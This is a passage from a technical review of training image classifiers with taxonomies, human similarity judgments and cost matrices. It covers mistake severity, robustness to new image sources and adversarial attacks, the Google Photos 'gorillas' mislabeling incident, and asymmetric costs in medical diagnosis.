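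The closest thing to a severity measurement is a check of the ResNet-50 results on aircraft. HACE identified the family (such as Boeing 737) at least as well as cross-entropy in 59 of 70 families, with an average gain of 7.2 points. But it also identified the exact aircraft 80.6% of the time, compared with 69.9% for cross-entropy. If two-thirds of the mistakes put the aircraft in the wrong family, making 10.7 points fewer mistakes would raise family accuracy by about 7 points even if the mix of mild and severe mistakes stayed the same. Comparing the average height of the two networks' mistakes would show whether HACE's were less severe.

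### Diatoms: the same number of mistakes, but milder

The largest reduction in severity comes from *Hierarchical Deep Learning for Diatom Image Classification*, which compares a flat network with one that predicts the taxonomic class first, then the order, family, genus and species. Each later step uses the image features and the probabilities from the steps above, and a mask rules out anything outside the group just chosen. During training, the true label determines the mask.

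Both networks misidentified 67 of the 219 test images:

| Closest group shared with the true species | Flat network | Hierarchical network |
|---|---|---|
| Genus | 45 | 62 |
| Family | 1 | 0 |
| Order | 3 | 2 |
| Class | 15 | 2 |
| None of these | 3 | 1 |

The mean severity fell from 1.96 to 1.21. The hierarchical network would be better under any sensible penalties, because it had the same error rate and made fewer mistakes at every distance beyond the genus.

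This can happen because, with the masks, the part of the network that names species only learned to choose within the right genus, so it depends on the steps above it. Without the masks, its accuracy dropped from 69.4% to 42.0%. The steps above it identified the right genus for more than 97% of the images.

That reliability may be partly an artefact of the training data. Before the final stage, which used a set of 1,456 diatom images, the hierarchical network trained in four earlier stages on larger sets of up to 3,522. The flat network did not go through these earlier stages. The study split each set into training and test images separately and doesn't mention keeping the final test images out of the earlier stages. Some of the 219 final test images had probably appeared in training with their genus, family and order labels. Even without overlap, the extra images would help with the groups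 on which the hierarchical network did better.

The results also seem to come from a single run. A fair repeat would give the flat network the same earlier training and keep one test set separate throughout.

### Evidence at each branch

*H2EDL* (Liu and Zhuang, 2026) also breaks the answer into a series of choices down the tree, but its network gives each option at every branching point a score of zero or more for the evidence supporting it. The basic version adds 1 to each score, then divides by the new total to get the probabilities.

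Suppose the network's evidence is 7 for dog and 1 for vehicle. Adding 1 to each gives adjusted scores of 8 and 2, so dog gets a probability of 0.8. Within dog, the evidence is 1 for husky and 0 for beagle, which gives adjusted scores of 2 and 1. Husky therefore gets 0.67 within dog and 0.53 overall. The network also outputs its uncertainty, which is the number of options divided by the total adjusted score. This is 2/10 for the group and 2/3 for the breed, so the evidence is fairly good for the group but thin for the breed.

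Liu and Zhuang trained ResNet-50 networks on photographs of aircraft and of skin lesions, three times each. On the aircraft, the new method and flat cross-entropy were about equally accurate. When the predicted aircraft was wrong, the manufacturer was still right 38.9% of the time with flat cross-entropy and 46.2% of the time with the new method. They report a smaller improvement on the skin lesions.

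Part of the aircraft result may come from how an answer is chosen from each network's probabilities. When Liu and Zhuang added up the probabilities of each manufacturer's aircraft and picked the most probable manufacturer, the flat network's accuracy, averaged over manufacturers, was 77.1%, and the new method's was 78.0%. The gap is much smaller here, which suggests that the flat network's probabilities already contained most of the information needed to identify the manufacturer. The minimum-risk rule uses the same kind of information, but Liu and Zhuang didn't include it in their comparison.

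The aircraft networks were also surprisingly inaccurate. The flat one averaged 53.6% accuracy over the 100 kinds of aircraft. Chang and colleagues reached 88.1% on the same dataset with a network that named only the exact aircraft. Their network had the same design, was also pretrained on ImageNet, and was trained for as many passes. A network that is wrong almost half the time has a much larger number of severe mistakes to correct than one that is wrong 12% of the time.

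It also isn't clear how much the tree contributed. Liu and Zhuang trained a network with an ordinary softmax at each branch, similar to Redmon and Farhadi's, but published severity figures only for flat cross-entropy and their own method. At one middle level of the skin-lesion taxonomy, the network with ordinary softmaxes averaged 55.2% accuracy, no better than flat cross-entropy at 55.5%. Their method reached 59.3%. A flat network trained with evidence scores reached 57.7%, though its results varied a lot between runs. This suggests that at least some of the gain came from the evidence scores rather than the hierarchy.

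The tree is more clearly useful when some labels are incomplete, as when a skin clinic has recorded only the broad type of a lesion. Liu and Zhuang removed the detailed label from three-quarters of the training images and kept the broad one. Their network's average accuracy on the broad types fell by 0.4 points, from 87.4% to 87.0%, while a flat network that ignored the incompletely labelled images lost 3.8 points. For naming the exact type of lesion, however, ignoring those images worked just as well, with 52.0% accuracy compared with 51.2% for Liu and Zhuang's network.

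### Why the gains differ so much

Garg and colleagues' results are the easiest to compare, because they all come from one method, HAF, tested on three datasets. HAF reduced mistake severity by almost 5% on CIFAR-100 and iNaturalist-19 and by 0.3% on tieredImageNet-H.

The amount of training data may explain some of this. TieredImageNet-H has 700 training photographs per class, CIFAR-100 has 450 and iNaturalist-19 about 186. The diatom study, with the largest reduction in severity, had only about 12 per species in its final stage. This fits Urbani and colleagues' finding that hierarchical losses helped most with small training sets. But data can't be the whole explanation, because the gains on CIFAR-100 and iNaturalist-19 were nearly the same, although CIFAR-100 has more than twice as many photographs per class.

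Pretraining is another likely factor. Garg and colleagues started from a network pretrained on ImageNet for both larger datasets. All 608 classes of tieredImageNet-H come from ImageNet, so the network had probably already learned to separate them with flat cross-entropy. They then trained it on tieredImageNet-H at a learning rate of only 0.00001, compared with 0.01 for the pretrained layers on iNaturalist-19, so HAF had less opportunity to change the features. Training on tieredImageNet-H from scratch, with and without HAF, would test this directly.

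The shape of the tree also affects measured severity. Garg and colleagues found that most classes in tieredImageNet-H have no relative at height 1. If a class's closest relative is at height 5, even the mildest possible mistake has a severity of 5, and no training method can lower that. This helps explain why severity on that tree stays near 7 with every method, and why percentage changes look small. It doesn't explain why HAF barely changed the number of answers in the wrong top-level group, since that count doesn't depend on the height of the mildest mistakes.

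A taxonomy may also help less when it doesn't match what things look like. Chang and colleagues compared handmade trees with trees that two automatic clustering methods built from the photographs, and the handmade trees gave higher accuracy on all three datasets. On the birds, accuracy was 86.8% with the handmade tree and 85.0% and 85.5% with the automatic ones. They didn't measure severity, and another clustering method might do better. But the result suggests that the groups people make contain useful information that these methods didn't find in the photographs.

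Weak baselines can make any of these effects look larger. In the same comparison, the handmade tree seems to add 2.7 points on the birds over an ordinary ResNet, but the ResNet's accuracy of 84.1% came from an earlier paper by other researchers. When Chang and colleagues trained the ordinary network themselves, using smaller images, it scored 78.3% on the birds, compared with 78.0% for their method. It did slightly worse than their method on aircraft and cars.

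## Does training on hierarchies or human similarity make models more robust?

Training on people's judgments of what looks alike has made networks more accurate on unfamiliar photographs, often by only a few percentage points. Training on WordNet's tree has had less consistent effects. It's often unclear whether similarity between classes produced these gains, because softer training targets or a stronger teacher network could also explain them. Networks trained on people's labels still failed almost completely against a strong adversarial attack.

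### Three meanings of robustness

Researchers usually test a classifier on photographs that come from the same source as its training set. A robust classifier also copes with images that differ from that set, and they can differ in several ways:

- **New image sources.** The classes stay the same, but the pictures come from elsewhere. ImageNet-V2 repeats ImageNet's original collection procedure. ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings, ImageNet-R contains art and other renditions, and ObjectNet shows objects in unusual positions and settings. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that a standard network got wrong.
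- **Unseen subtypes.** A classifier learns the class "dog" from huskies and beagles, then has to recognise a malamute as a dog.
- **Adversarial examples.** Someone alters a photograph, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier gets it wrong.

The "A" in ImageNet-A stands for "adversarial", but nobody altered its photographs, so it tests new image sources.

A method that raises accuracy on ordinary test photographs will often raise it on images from new sources too. The gain on new sources is therefore evidence of robustness only if it is larger than the gain on ordinary photographs would predict.

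Shi and colleagues explain why training with a taxonomy might make a network more robust. A network can learn to recognise ostriches by their long necks and legs, or by the grass they often stand on. A drawing of an ostrich still shows the neck but not the grass, so a network that relies on the bird's shape should do better on drawings. When it does make mistakes, it should confuse ostriches with birds of a similar shape, such as flamingos and cranes, rather than with lions, which also appear on grass. If this is right, penalising confusions between ostriches and lions could push a network towards features that work in more settings.

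### Labels that record disagreement

CIFAR-10 is a set of photographs, each 32 pixels wide, in ten classes such as cat, dog, ship and truck. Many are hard to make out, and *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) used this to measure how people's answers vary. The study collected 511,400 labels for the 10,000 test photographs, or about 51 each. Each of the 2,571 participants saw 200 photographs and clicked on one of the ten class names for each.

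The training target for each photograph was the share of people who chose each class. If 40 of 50 people call a blurry animal a cat and the other ten call it a dog, the target is 0.8 for cat and 0.2 for dog. Unlike taxonomic soft labels, these targets can differ between photographs of the same class. About 30% of the photographs accounted for most of the disagreement.

The team trained eight network designs on these targets and, for comparison, on ordinary one-hot labels. Only CIFAR-10's test photographs had the new labels, so the team trained the networks on 9,000 of those at a time and used the 50,000 photographs of the usual training set as a test set. The most distant test set, ImageNet-Far, consisted of shrunken ImageNet pictures. The team counted ibexes and gazelles as deer and zebras as horses, so the set included unseen subtypes as well as a new image source.

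| Test set and measure | One-hot labels | People's labels |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, accuracy (%) | 83.5 | 84.5 |
| ImageNet-Far, accuracy (%) | 49.4 | 51.4 |
| CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet-Far, cross-entropy | 2.9 | 1.8 |

Training on people's labels raised accuracy for every network design on every test set, but it didn't clearly help more with unfamiliar photographs than with familiar ones. Peterson and colleagues stressed that the gain grew as the test photographs became less familiar, from one percentage point on CIFAR-10 to two on ImageNet-Far. However, the networks also made far more mistakes on ImageNet-Far. By our calculation, people's labels removed about 6% of the mistakes on CIFAR-10 and 4% of those on ImageNet-Far.

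The more impressive-looking fall in cross-entropy can happen without a single answer changing. Suppose a network is right on 80% of photographs. It gives the true class a probability of 0.99 when it's right and 0.001 when it's wrong, for an average loss of 1.39. If it becomes less confident and gives the true class 0.9 when it's right and 0.02 when it's wrong, the loss falls to 0.87 although its accuracy is still 80%. In the experiment, networks trained on people's labels were much less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right. That is a useful gain in calibration rather than in recognising unfamiliar images.

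### Similarity or softness?

Any soft target discourages overconfidence, whether or not it reflects which classes look alike. To separate the two effects, Peterson and colleagues first trained networks on CIFAR-10's 50,000 ordinary training photographs. They then fine-tuned them on the relabelled photographs with several kinds of target:

- *Mixup* blends two photographs and their labels, for example 70% cat and 30% ship. The targets are soft but ignore which classes look alike.
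- Class-level targets average people's labels over all the photographs of a class, so every cat gets the same target. These resemble taxonomic soft labels, with people's confusions in place of a tree.
- Sampled labels are one-hot, but each time the network sees a photograph, a new label comes from a random draw weighted by people's answers.

The table gives cross-entropy, which we averaged over the eight networks. CIFAR-10.1 is a newer test set with the same mix of subclasses as CIFAR-10.

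| Fine-tuning target | Held-out photographs, people's labels | Held-out photographs, official labels | CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| Mixup | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| Class-level | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| People's labels for each photograph | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| Sampled from people's labels | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.37 |

Networks trained on labels specific to each photograph best matched people's answers on new photographs. On CIFAR-10.1, however, ten fixed labels, one per class, gave about five-sixths of the improvement over one-hot labels that the photograph-specific labels gave, so knowing which particular photographs confuse people added little there.

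Peterson and colleagues concluded that the benefits came from imitating human uncertainty and not just from using soft targets. Their comparison with mixup gives some support for this, but mixup also changes the images, so it isn't a clean control. They didn't compare against ordinary label smoothing, which alone raised several networks' accuracy in the HACE experiments on birds. A stricter test would keep the probability that people's labels gave the labelled class for each photograph and spread the rest evenly over the other nine classes. If the network did just as well, the similarity information wouldn't matter.

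### Do milder mistakes on ImageNet predict accuracy elsewhere?

In their study of label-trained and vision-language models, Shi and colleagues also asked whether the severity of a model's mistakes on ImageNet predicts its accuracy on images from other sources. The table shows how strongly top-1 accuracy on each new set correlated with accuracy and with mistake severity on ImageNet. A value of 1 means the points lie exactly on a line. The table omits the signs, since lower severity goes with higher accuracy.

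| New test set | All models: accuracy | All models: severity | Label-trained: accuracy | Label-trained: severity | Vision-language: accuracy | Vision-language: severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.09 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
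| ObjectNet | 0.52 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Across all 75 models, the severity of a model's mistakes on ImageNet predicted its accuracy on the other test sets far better than its ImageNet accuracy did, except on ImageNet-V2, which closely resembles ImageNet. For example, an ordinary ResNet-50 correctly classified 73.3% of ImageNet's test photographs, while a vision-language model built on a similar network managed only 57.9%. But the vision-language model made milder mistakes, and its accuracy on ImageNet-R was 56.2%, compared with 36.1% for the ResNet-50.

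Within either family, though, accuracy predicts performance on new sources about as well as severity does. Severity predicts better across the whole group mainly because it differs between the two families. The vision-language models make milder mistakes and also perform better on new sources, but they differ from the others in their training data and in learning from text, and either difference could cause both results. Severity can still help someone choose between models from different families, but the correlation doesn't show that reducing the severity of a given model's mistakes will make it more robust.

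Shi and colleagues themselves pointed out that a model could make the mildest possible mistakes and still have zero accuracy if it always named the wrong class closest to the true one.

They also simulated their explanation with two small classifiers and four artificial classes. One classifier used a feature that matched the tree, and the other used one that didn't. The second made fewer mistakes on familiar data (14% against 33%), but its error rose to 75% on new data where its feature was missing, while the first one's was 32%. The simulation shows that the explanation is coherent, but not that real images work this way, because the researchers chose which feature would disappear.

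The prediction did not require WordNet. The team also built 75 other trees by grouping classes according to each model's features. With these trees, the average correlation was 0.93 on ObjectNet and between 0.66 and 0.77 on the drawings, renditions and ImageNet-A.

### Training on distances in the tree

Shi and colleagues tested for a causal effect by adding a taxonomy-aware term to the loss. They froze each network's features and trained only a new final layer, using cross-entropy either alone or with soft targets based on WordNet distances. In some runs, they then averaged the weights of the two layers.

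The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-R in percent, for settings that didn't lower accuracy on ImageNet itself.

| Network | Cross-entropy | With tree-based targets | With tree-based targets and averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 31.9 | 32.4 | 33.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 36.5 | 42.5 | 42.5 |
| ViT-B | 40.5 | 40.4 | 41.5 |
| ViT-L | 42.2 | 42.2 | 43.6 |
| ConvNeXt | 42.4 | 42.3 | 44.3 |
| Swin | 43.5 | 44.2 | 45.3 |

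The six-point gain for ResNet-50 is an exception. The five other networks gained between one and two points when the team combined tree-based targets with layer averaging. For three of them, the targets made no real difference without averaging, and averaging alone changed accuracy by less than a point. Tree-based targets alone produced similar gains when the team accepted slightly lower accuracy on ImageNet. The team chose settings for that version that favoured the new sources, so its results may be somewhat inflated if they made the choice on the same test photographs.

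This experiment doesn't include label smoothing either, and the tree-based targets may be more like smoothing than their name suggests. As printed, the formula gives a wrong class a weight of $1 - d^{25}$, where $d$ is its distance from the label divided by the largest distance in the tree. At half the largest distance, the weight is 0.99999997, almost the same as the label's own weight of 1. If the code follows that formula, the added term treats nearly all classes alike and gives noticeably lower weights only to the most distant ones.

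The best evidence that the choice of tree matters comes from comparing WordNet with trees built from networks' features. With ResNet-18, four such trees raised accuracy on ImageNet-R by 0.5 to 1.8 points, while WordNet raised it by 3.2. But on ImageNet-A, WordNet did slightly worse than the other trees. The trees also spread the target differently, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of similarity either.

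Shi and colleagues also ran a simpler experiment that involved no training. CLIP, a vision-language model, classifies a photograph by comparing it with a written description of each class. They replaced descriptions such as "dalmatian" with "dalmatian, which is a type of dog, which is a type of animal", and accuracy rose by 1.8 to 4.0 points on the five new sets. Randomly chosen parent groups lowered accuracy on all five, so it mattered that the groups were correct. But the correct groups also raised accuracy on ImageNet itself by 3.7 points, so the model improved at the task in general, and the gap between familiar and unfamiliar sources stayed about the same.

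### Teaching networks which things people find similar

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, changed the features themselves and took the relations between classes from people instead of WordNet. They started with an existing dataset in which 12,340 people saw three pictures of objects at a time and picked the odd one out, giving 4.7 million answers in total. A person who picks the truck from a husky, a malamute and a truck is implying that the two dogs are the most similar pair.

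Even 4.7 million answers cover only 1,854 pictures, so the team used them to train a teacher that could judge any picture:

1. They took SigLIP, a large network trained on images paired with text, and learned a linear transformation of its features that made it agree with people more often. Its agreement with people's choices rose from 44.2% to 61.7%. Guessing would give 33.3%, and because people disagree with one another, the estimated ceiling was 66.7%.
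2. They sorted ImageNet's training photographs into clusters by the teacher's features. They then drew ten million sets of three, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the teacher's judgments.
3. They fine-tuned other networks, the students, to reproduce those judgments.

The judgments are probabilities. If $s_{ab}$ is the similarity of the features of photographs $a$ and $b$, the probability that they are the most similar of the three pairs is

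$$p_{ab} = \frac{e^{s_{ab}}}{e^{s_{ab}} + e^{s_{ac}} + e^{s_{bc}}}$$

If the two dogs have a similarity of 3 and each has a similarity of 0.5 to the truck, the teacher gives the pair of dogs a probability of 0.86 and each of the other pairs 0.07. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's three probabilities and the student's, plus a penalty for moving the student's weights far from their starting values. The student can therefore keep most of the fine distinctions it has learned while it rearranges the broader groups.

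Muttenthaler and colleagues asked 473 people to pick the odd one out of three photographs, to see what the students had lacked before alignment. When two photographs came from one class and the third from another, a large network trained on ImageNet's labels matched people's majority choice 94% of the time before alignment. When the photographs came from three broadly different categories, a smaller network with the same training matched it only 36% of the time, barely better than guessing. After alignment, every student matched the majority at least 65% of the time on these broad comparisons.

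This is compatible with the finding that confusions in flat-trained networks follow WordNet's groups. Confusions mostly involve a class's closest neighbours, so they show little about how a network arranges classes it would never confuse. In one ImageNet-trained network, for example, lizards were close to some plants and fruits because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds. Alignment moved the lizards closer to other animals.

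The team then trained a new final layer on each network's features from before and after alignment. On ImageNet-A, alignment made every network more accurate, by up to 9.5 percentage points. With one labelled photograph per class, it raised accuracy in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset.

The team also used BREEDS, a set of four benchmarks that Santurkar, Tsipras and Madry introduced in 2020, in which the training and test photographs of a class show different subtypes. Alignment improved accuracy on all four benchmarks for every type of network, especially the one trained on ImageNet's labels. But BREEDS and the alignment procedure both use photographs from ImageNet, so the subtypes were new to the final layer but not to the network underneath. The result is good evidence that aligned features make it easier to extend a class from one subtype to another, but weaker evidence that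 they help with animals or objects the network has never encountered.

These are the strongest robustness results for any method based on similarity, but the human judgments may not account for all of the gain. The students also learned from a powerful teacher trained on a huge number of captioned images. When the team repeated the procedure with the original SigLIP, before its adjustment to people's judgments, one student's agreement with people on the first collection of pictures rose from 35% to 47%. With the adjusted teacher, it reached 60%, so about half of the improvement required no human judgments. The main robustness results compare each network only before and after the full procedure, so they don't show how much of the accuracy gain came from the human judgments and how much from the original teacher.

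Muttenthaler and colleagues also caution that their method ignores context, although people judge similarity differently in different situations. These judgments may differ systematically between individuals and cultures, and some are inconsistent, so matching them perfectly isn't always desirable.

### Deliberate attacks

Peterson and colleagues attacked their fine-tuned CIFAR-10 networks in two ways. Under the weaker attack, networks tuned on people's labels averaged 24.5% accuracy, compared with 20.8% for networks tuned on one-hot labels. Five of the eight designs did better with people's labels, two did worse and one did the same. The largest gain was from 17% to 29%.

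The stronger attack reduced accuracy to 0% for the networks tuned on one-hot labels and 1% for those tuned on people's labels, so people's labels provided almost no protection. Cross-entropy rose more slowly with people's labels, which Peterson and colleagues took to mean that these networks require more effort to attack, but lower confidence could again explain the difference. In the attack tests, they also compared people's labels only with one-hot labels, so softer targets of any kind might have produced the same small benefit.

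A taxonomy is more informative about which wrong answer an attack produces. Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, studied 289,244 images that were altered to fool one network and also fooled another. They started with photographs that all seven of their networks classified correctly. In 71% of cases, the wrong answer was among the five most probable classes for the unaltered photograph.

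The next table shows how often the wrong answer was in the same WordNet group as the correct class. Even random errors would stay within a large group more often than a small one, so we added the share expected if every wrong class were equally likely.

| Group | Classes | Wrong answers in the same group (%) | Expected at random (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisms | 410 | 90.0 | 41 |
| Canines | 130 | 84.6 | 13 |
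| Birds | 59 | 71.4 | 6 |
| Insects | 27 | 56.9 | 3 |
| Felines | 13 | 51.3 | 1 |
| Arachnids | 9 | 52.3 | 1 |

Most of these attacks on animal photographs therefore produced the kind of mistake that networks make anyway, such as naming the wrong breed of dog. When the photographs showed artifacts, the answers stayed in the same group less often. Ozbulak and colleagues question whether confusing two brown dog breeds should count as much as misreading a road sign in front of a self-driving car. Accuracy under attack counts these mistakes equally, but a test that also reports mistake severity would distinguish them.

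Ozbulak and colleagues' figures are less reassuring about an attacker who wants a particular wrong answer. They counted any wrong answer from the second network, and attackers rarely get a second network to give the exact answer they chose. An attacker with direct access to a network can aim for a distant class. The study tested standard networks, so its results don't show whether taxonomy-aware training would make such an attack harder or the resulting mistake less severe.

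## What if the real costs do not follow the taxonomy?

Taxonomy-aware losses use distance in a tree as a stand-in for harm, but it can be a very poor one. Engineers can replace the tree with costs that match the harm, which changes which class a network predicts when its confidence is low. It's much less certain that better costs also help a network distinguish classes that look alike.

### A near miss in the tree and a grave insult

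In 2015 Jacky Alciné, a programmer in Brooklyn, discovered that Google's new Photos app had grouped pictures of him and a friend, who are both Black, under the heading "Gorillas". A Google engineer replied to his complaint within about two hours and asked to examine his data, according to CBS News' *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans*. ANSA's *Google apologises for tagging black people as 'gorillas'* (2015) reported that the company apologised and that the same engineer said the app had also labelled people of all races as dogs.

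People and gorillas belong to the same biological family, so calling a person a gorilla has an LCA height of 2 in a tree with levels for species, genus, family, order and class. Calling a person a dog has a height of 4, because people and dogs share only the class of mammals. HXE with this tree would put less weight on telling people from gorillas than on telling people from dogs. But the gorilla label was the more serious mistake, because racists have long compared Black people to apes. A cost matrix also can't reflect how the harm depended on who was in the photograph, because it has only one entry for calling a person a gorilla.

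Google responded by blocking the label. In January 2018 a spokesperson told Wired that "gorilla" had been blocked since the incident, and that "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" were blocked too, according to the copy of the article in the AI Incident Database. The block still seemed to be in place in May 2023, when The New York Times searched for animals among 44 of its own images. Google Photos found the cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, chimpanzees or monkeys, although some images showed primates, according to PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023). Apple's app couldn't find gorillas either, according to The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023).

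We can treat the block as an extreme setting of the minimum-risk rule. Suppose the penalty is 1 for leaving a gorilla unlabelled and 10,000 for labelling a person as a gorilla. The app should then use the label only when the probability that the picture shows a person is below about 1 in 10,000. Few networks give reliable probabilities that small. Blocking the label amounts to making the second penalty infinite, which prevents the insult but also every correct use of the label.

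The block doesn't address the cause of the mistake. Two former Google employees said that the training set had too few photographs of Black people. AlgorithmWatch's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* lists this and prejudiced labelling among several possible causes of such labels, and argues that only an independent audit could determine the cause.

### Costs that fit another tree, or none

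The death cap, a deadly mushroom, and Caesar's mushroom, an edible one, both belong to the genus *Amanita*. In a biological tree, confusing them has an LCA height of 1, the lowest possible for a mistake. Confusing Caesar's mushroom with a chanterelle has a height of 4, though both are safe to eat.

A tree whose first split separated deadly mushrooms from edible ones would fix this. Confusing the death cap with either edible species would then carry a high penalty, and confusing the two edible species would carry a low one.

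Some costs don't fit any tree. For any three classes in a tree, either all three pairs meet at the same node, or two of the classes meet first and then both join the third at the same higher node. At least two of the three costs must therefore be equal, whatever cost we assign to each node. The mushroom costs, such as 100, 100 and 1, meet this condition. But if confusing a person with a gorilla costs 100, a person with a dog 10, and a gorilla with a dog 1, all three costs differ, so no tree can represent them.

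Even the examples researchers use to motivate taxonomy-aware training can conflict with WordNet. Bertinetto and colleagues point out that it is much worse for a self-driving car to mistake a person for a tree than to mistake a lamppost for a tree. But in WordNet, people and trees are both organisms, while a lamppost is an artifact. The lowest common ancestor of person and tree is therefore lower than that of lamppost and tree, so the taxonomy wrongly ranks mistaking a person for a tree as the less severe mistake.

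### WordNet's levels as units of severity

WordNet also has problems as a scale of severity, even when it ranks mistakes correctly. Garg and colleagues found that most classes in tieredImageNet-H have no relative at height 1, so their mildest mistakes count for more. One mistake on a class whose closest relative is at height 5 adds at least as much to total severity as five of the mildest mistakes on a class whose closest relative is at height 1.

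Suppose these minimum heights average 4 across a network's mistakes, and a new method lowers its mistake severity from 7.0 to 6.7. The published figure drops by 4%, but the part above the minimum drops by 10%. Subtracting each class's minimum height before averaging would correct for this, but severities still wouldn't be comparable between datasets, because the minimum also depends on which classes a dataset includes. Removing malamutes and the other sled dogs could raise the minimum for huskies, even though huskies and the network stay the same.

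LCA height also counts every step up the tree equally, and Karthik and colleagues proposed learning a weight for each edge instead. HXE could use such weights, since its formula accepts any weight at each split. Bertinetto and colleagues chose weights that depend only on depth because they were simple, and suggested that weights might instead depend on the number of branches. Someone would still have to choose or learn the weights, and no weights can remove the limit on the costs of three classes.

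### When the direction of a mistake matters

LCA height is symmetric, so mistaking a melanoma for a harmless mole has the same height as the reverse. But the first mistake can leave a cancer untreated, while the second usually leads to further tests.

Asymmetric costs change the probability at which a doctor or a program should act. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) gives an example where missing a case of pneumonia is 99 times as costly as a false alarm. If the probability of pneumonia is $p$, answering "healthy" has an expected cost of $99p$ and answering "pneumonia" has an expected cost of $1 - p$. The two are equal at $p = 0.01$, so the program should answer "pneumonia" whenever $p$ is above 1%.

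Developers often put such costs into the training loss. The study tested this practice in two applications. In both, the results were better when the network was trained with a standard loss and the costs were used only afterwards, to adjust its predictions.

Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026), in *Risk-Calibrated Learning*, put asymmetric costs into the loss for medical images. They multiply cross-entropy by a penalty that depends on the true class $y$ and the network's current top answer $\hat{y}$:

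$$L = M_{y,\hat{y}} \times (-\ln p_y)$$

In their main setting, the penalty $M$ is 20 when the network classifies a malignant case as benign and 5 when it classifies a benign case as malignant. It is 1 for right answers and for mistakes that stay within the benign or the malignant group. If a network gives melanoma a probability of 0.4 on a photograph of a melanoma, the loss is 0.92 when the remaining 0.6 is on another skin cancer and 18.3 when it is on a harmless mole.

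They tested the loss on brain scans, close-up photographs of skin lesions, and microscope images of breast and prostate tissue. They compared it with focal loss, a variant of cross-entropy that gives more weight to images that are hard for the network to classify. The table gives the share of malignant cases that each network classified as benign, and its accuracy on the exact class. For the brain scans, "malignant" means any tumour.

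| Images and network | Missed, focal loss (%) | Missed, new loss (%) | Accuracy, focal loss (%) | Accuracy, new loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, ResNet-50 | 39.4 | 18.2 | 80.9 | 76.1 |
| Skin, ViT-B16 | 43.3 | 24.1 | 76.3 | 69.0 |
| Prostate, ResNet-50 | 9.1 | 6.2 | 63.6 | 69.3 |
| Prostate, ViT-B16 | 10.7 | 0.8 | 71.1 | 57.8 |
| Breast, ResNet-50 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 53.8 | 56.0 |
| Breast, ViT-B16 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 54.8 | 47.8 |
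| Brain, ResNet-50 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.5 | 99.3 |
| Brain, ViT-B16 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 99.0 | 98.6 |

The new loss reduced the most serious mistakes in every comparison where any occurred without it. Accuracy fell in six of the eight comparisons. The largest relative reduction in missed cases was 92%, for ViT-B16 on prostate tissue, but accuracy there fell by 13 points.

False alarms also seem to have risen more than Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates say, judging by the accuracy figures. For ResNet-50 on the skin images, they report that missed malignant cases fell from 121 to 56, false alarms rose from 176 to 252, and mistakes within the benign or malignant group went from 113 to 109. The sum of all three counts doesn't match the accuracies, but the counts do fit a test set of about 1,510 images if the 176 and 252 already include the missed cases. False alarms would then have risen from 55 to 196. The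 network would have caught 65 more malignant cases and raised 141 more false alarms, a trade many doctors would still accept.

### What the penalties do to the decision

A simplified case with two classes, benign and malignant, shows how this loss reduces missed cases. The derivation is ours. Suppose a share $q$ of a group of similar-looking images is malignant, and the network gives "malignant" a probability close to 0.5. If that probability is just below 0.5, the network answers "benign", and its average loss is $\ln 2 \times (20q + 1 - q)$. If it is just above, the network answers "malignant", and the average is $\ln 2 \times (q + 5(1 - q))$. The second is lower when

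$$19q > 4(1-q)$$

which means when $q$ is above 4/23, or about 17%. The ideal network therefore answers "malignant" whenever at least 17% of such images are malignant, instead of the usual 50%.

For an ideal network, the assumption that the probability of "malignant" is close to 0.5 holds whenever the true share of malignant cases is between about 5% and 83%. When the network answers "benign", the penalty for missed cases pushes this probability up. Once it crosses 0.5, the penalty for false alarms pushes it back down. The network's answer is useful, but its probability is about the same for a slight suspicion as for a strong one.

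Some of the other settings that Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates tried on the skin images fit this account. With both penalties at 10, the calculated threshold is 50%, the same as with plain cross-entropy. The network missed 32.6% of malignant cases, compared with 39.1% for plain cross-entropy. With a penalty of 20 for missed cases and no extra penalty for false alarms, the threshold drops to about 1.5%. That network missed only 3.6% of malignant cases but called most images malignant.

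In the two-class case, the minimum-risk rule makes the same decisions without retraining, given accurate probabilities and costs of 19 for a missed case and 4 for a false alarm. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates didn't test that rule or a lower threshold on a network trained with cross-entropy, a comparison that matters given the results in *Misaligned by Design*. They did test a simpler change to training, giving more weight to rare classes, which reduced missed cases on the skin images to 25.7%. Their own loss reduced them to 18.2%, but the two networks may have had different numbers of false alarms.

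The penalties also leave out some medical distinctions. All prostate cancers are in one group, so mistaking the most aggressive grade for the mildest one has the same penalty as a right answer.

### Asking people which mistakes are unreasonable

Penalties can also come from people's judgments instead of a tree. In *Not all Failure Modes are Created Equal*, Olmo, Sengupta and Kambhampati (2020) showed 50 paid workers sample photographs of each CIFAR-10 class and asked them to rate, from 0 to 4, how reasonable it would be to mistake that class for each of the other nine. They then trained a network with these ratings as weights in the loss, so that it was penalised less for giving probability to a reasonable wrong answer. This works much like taxonomic soft labels.

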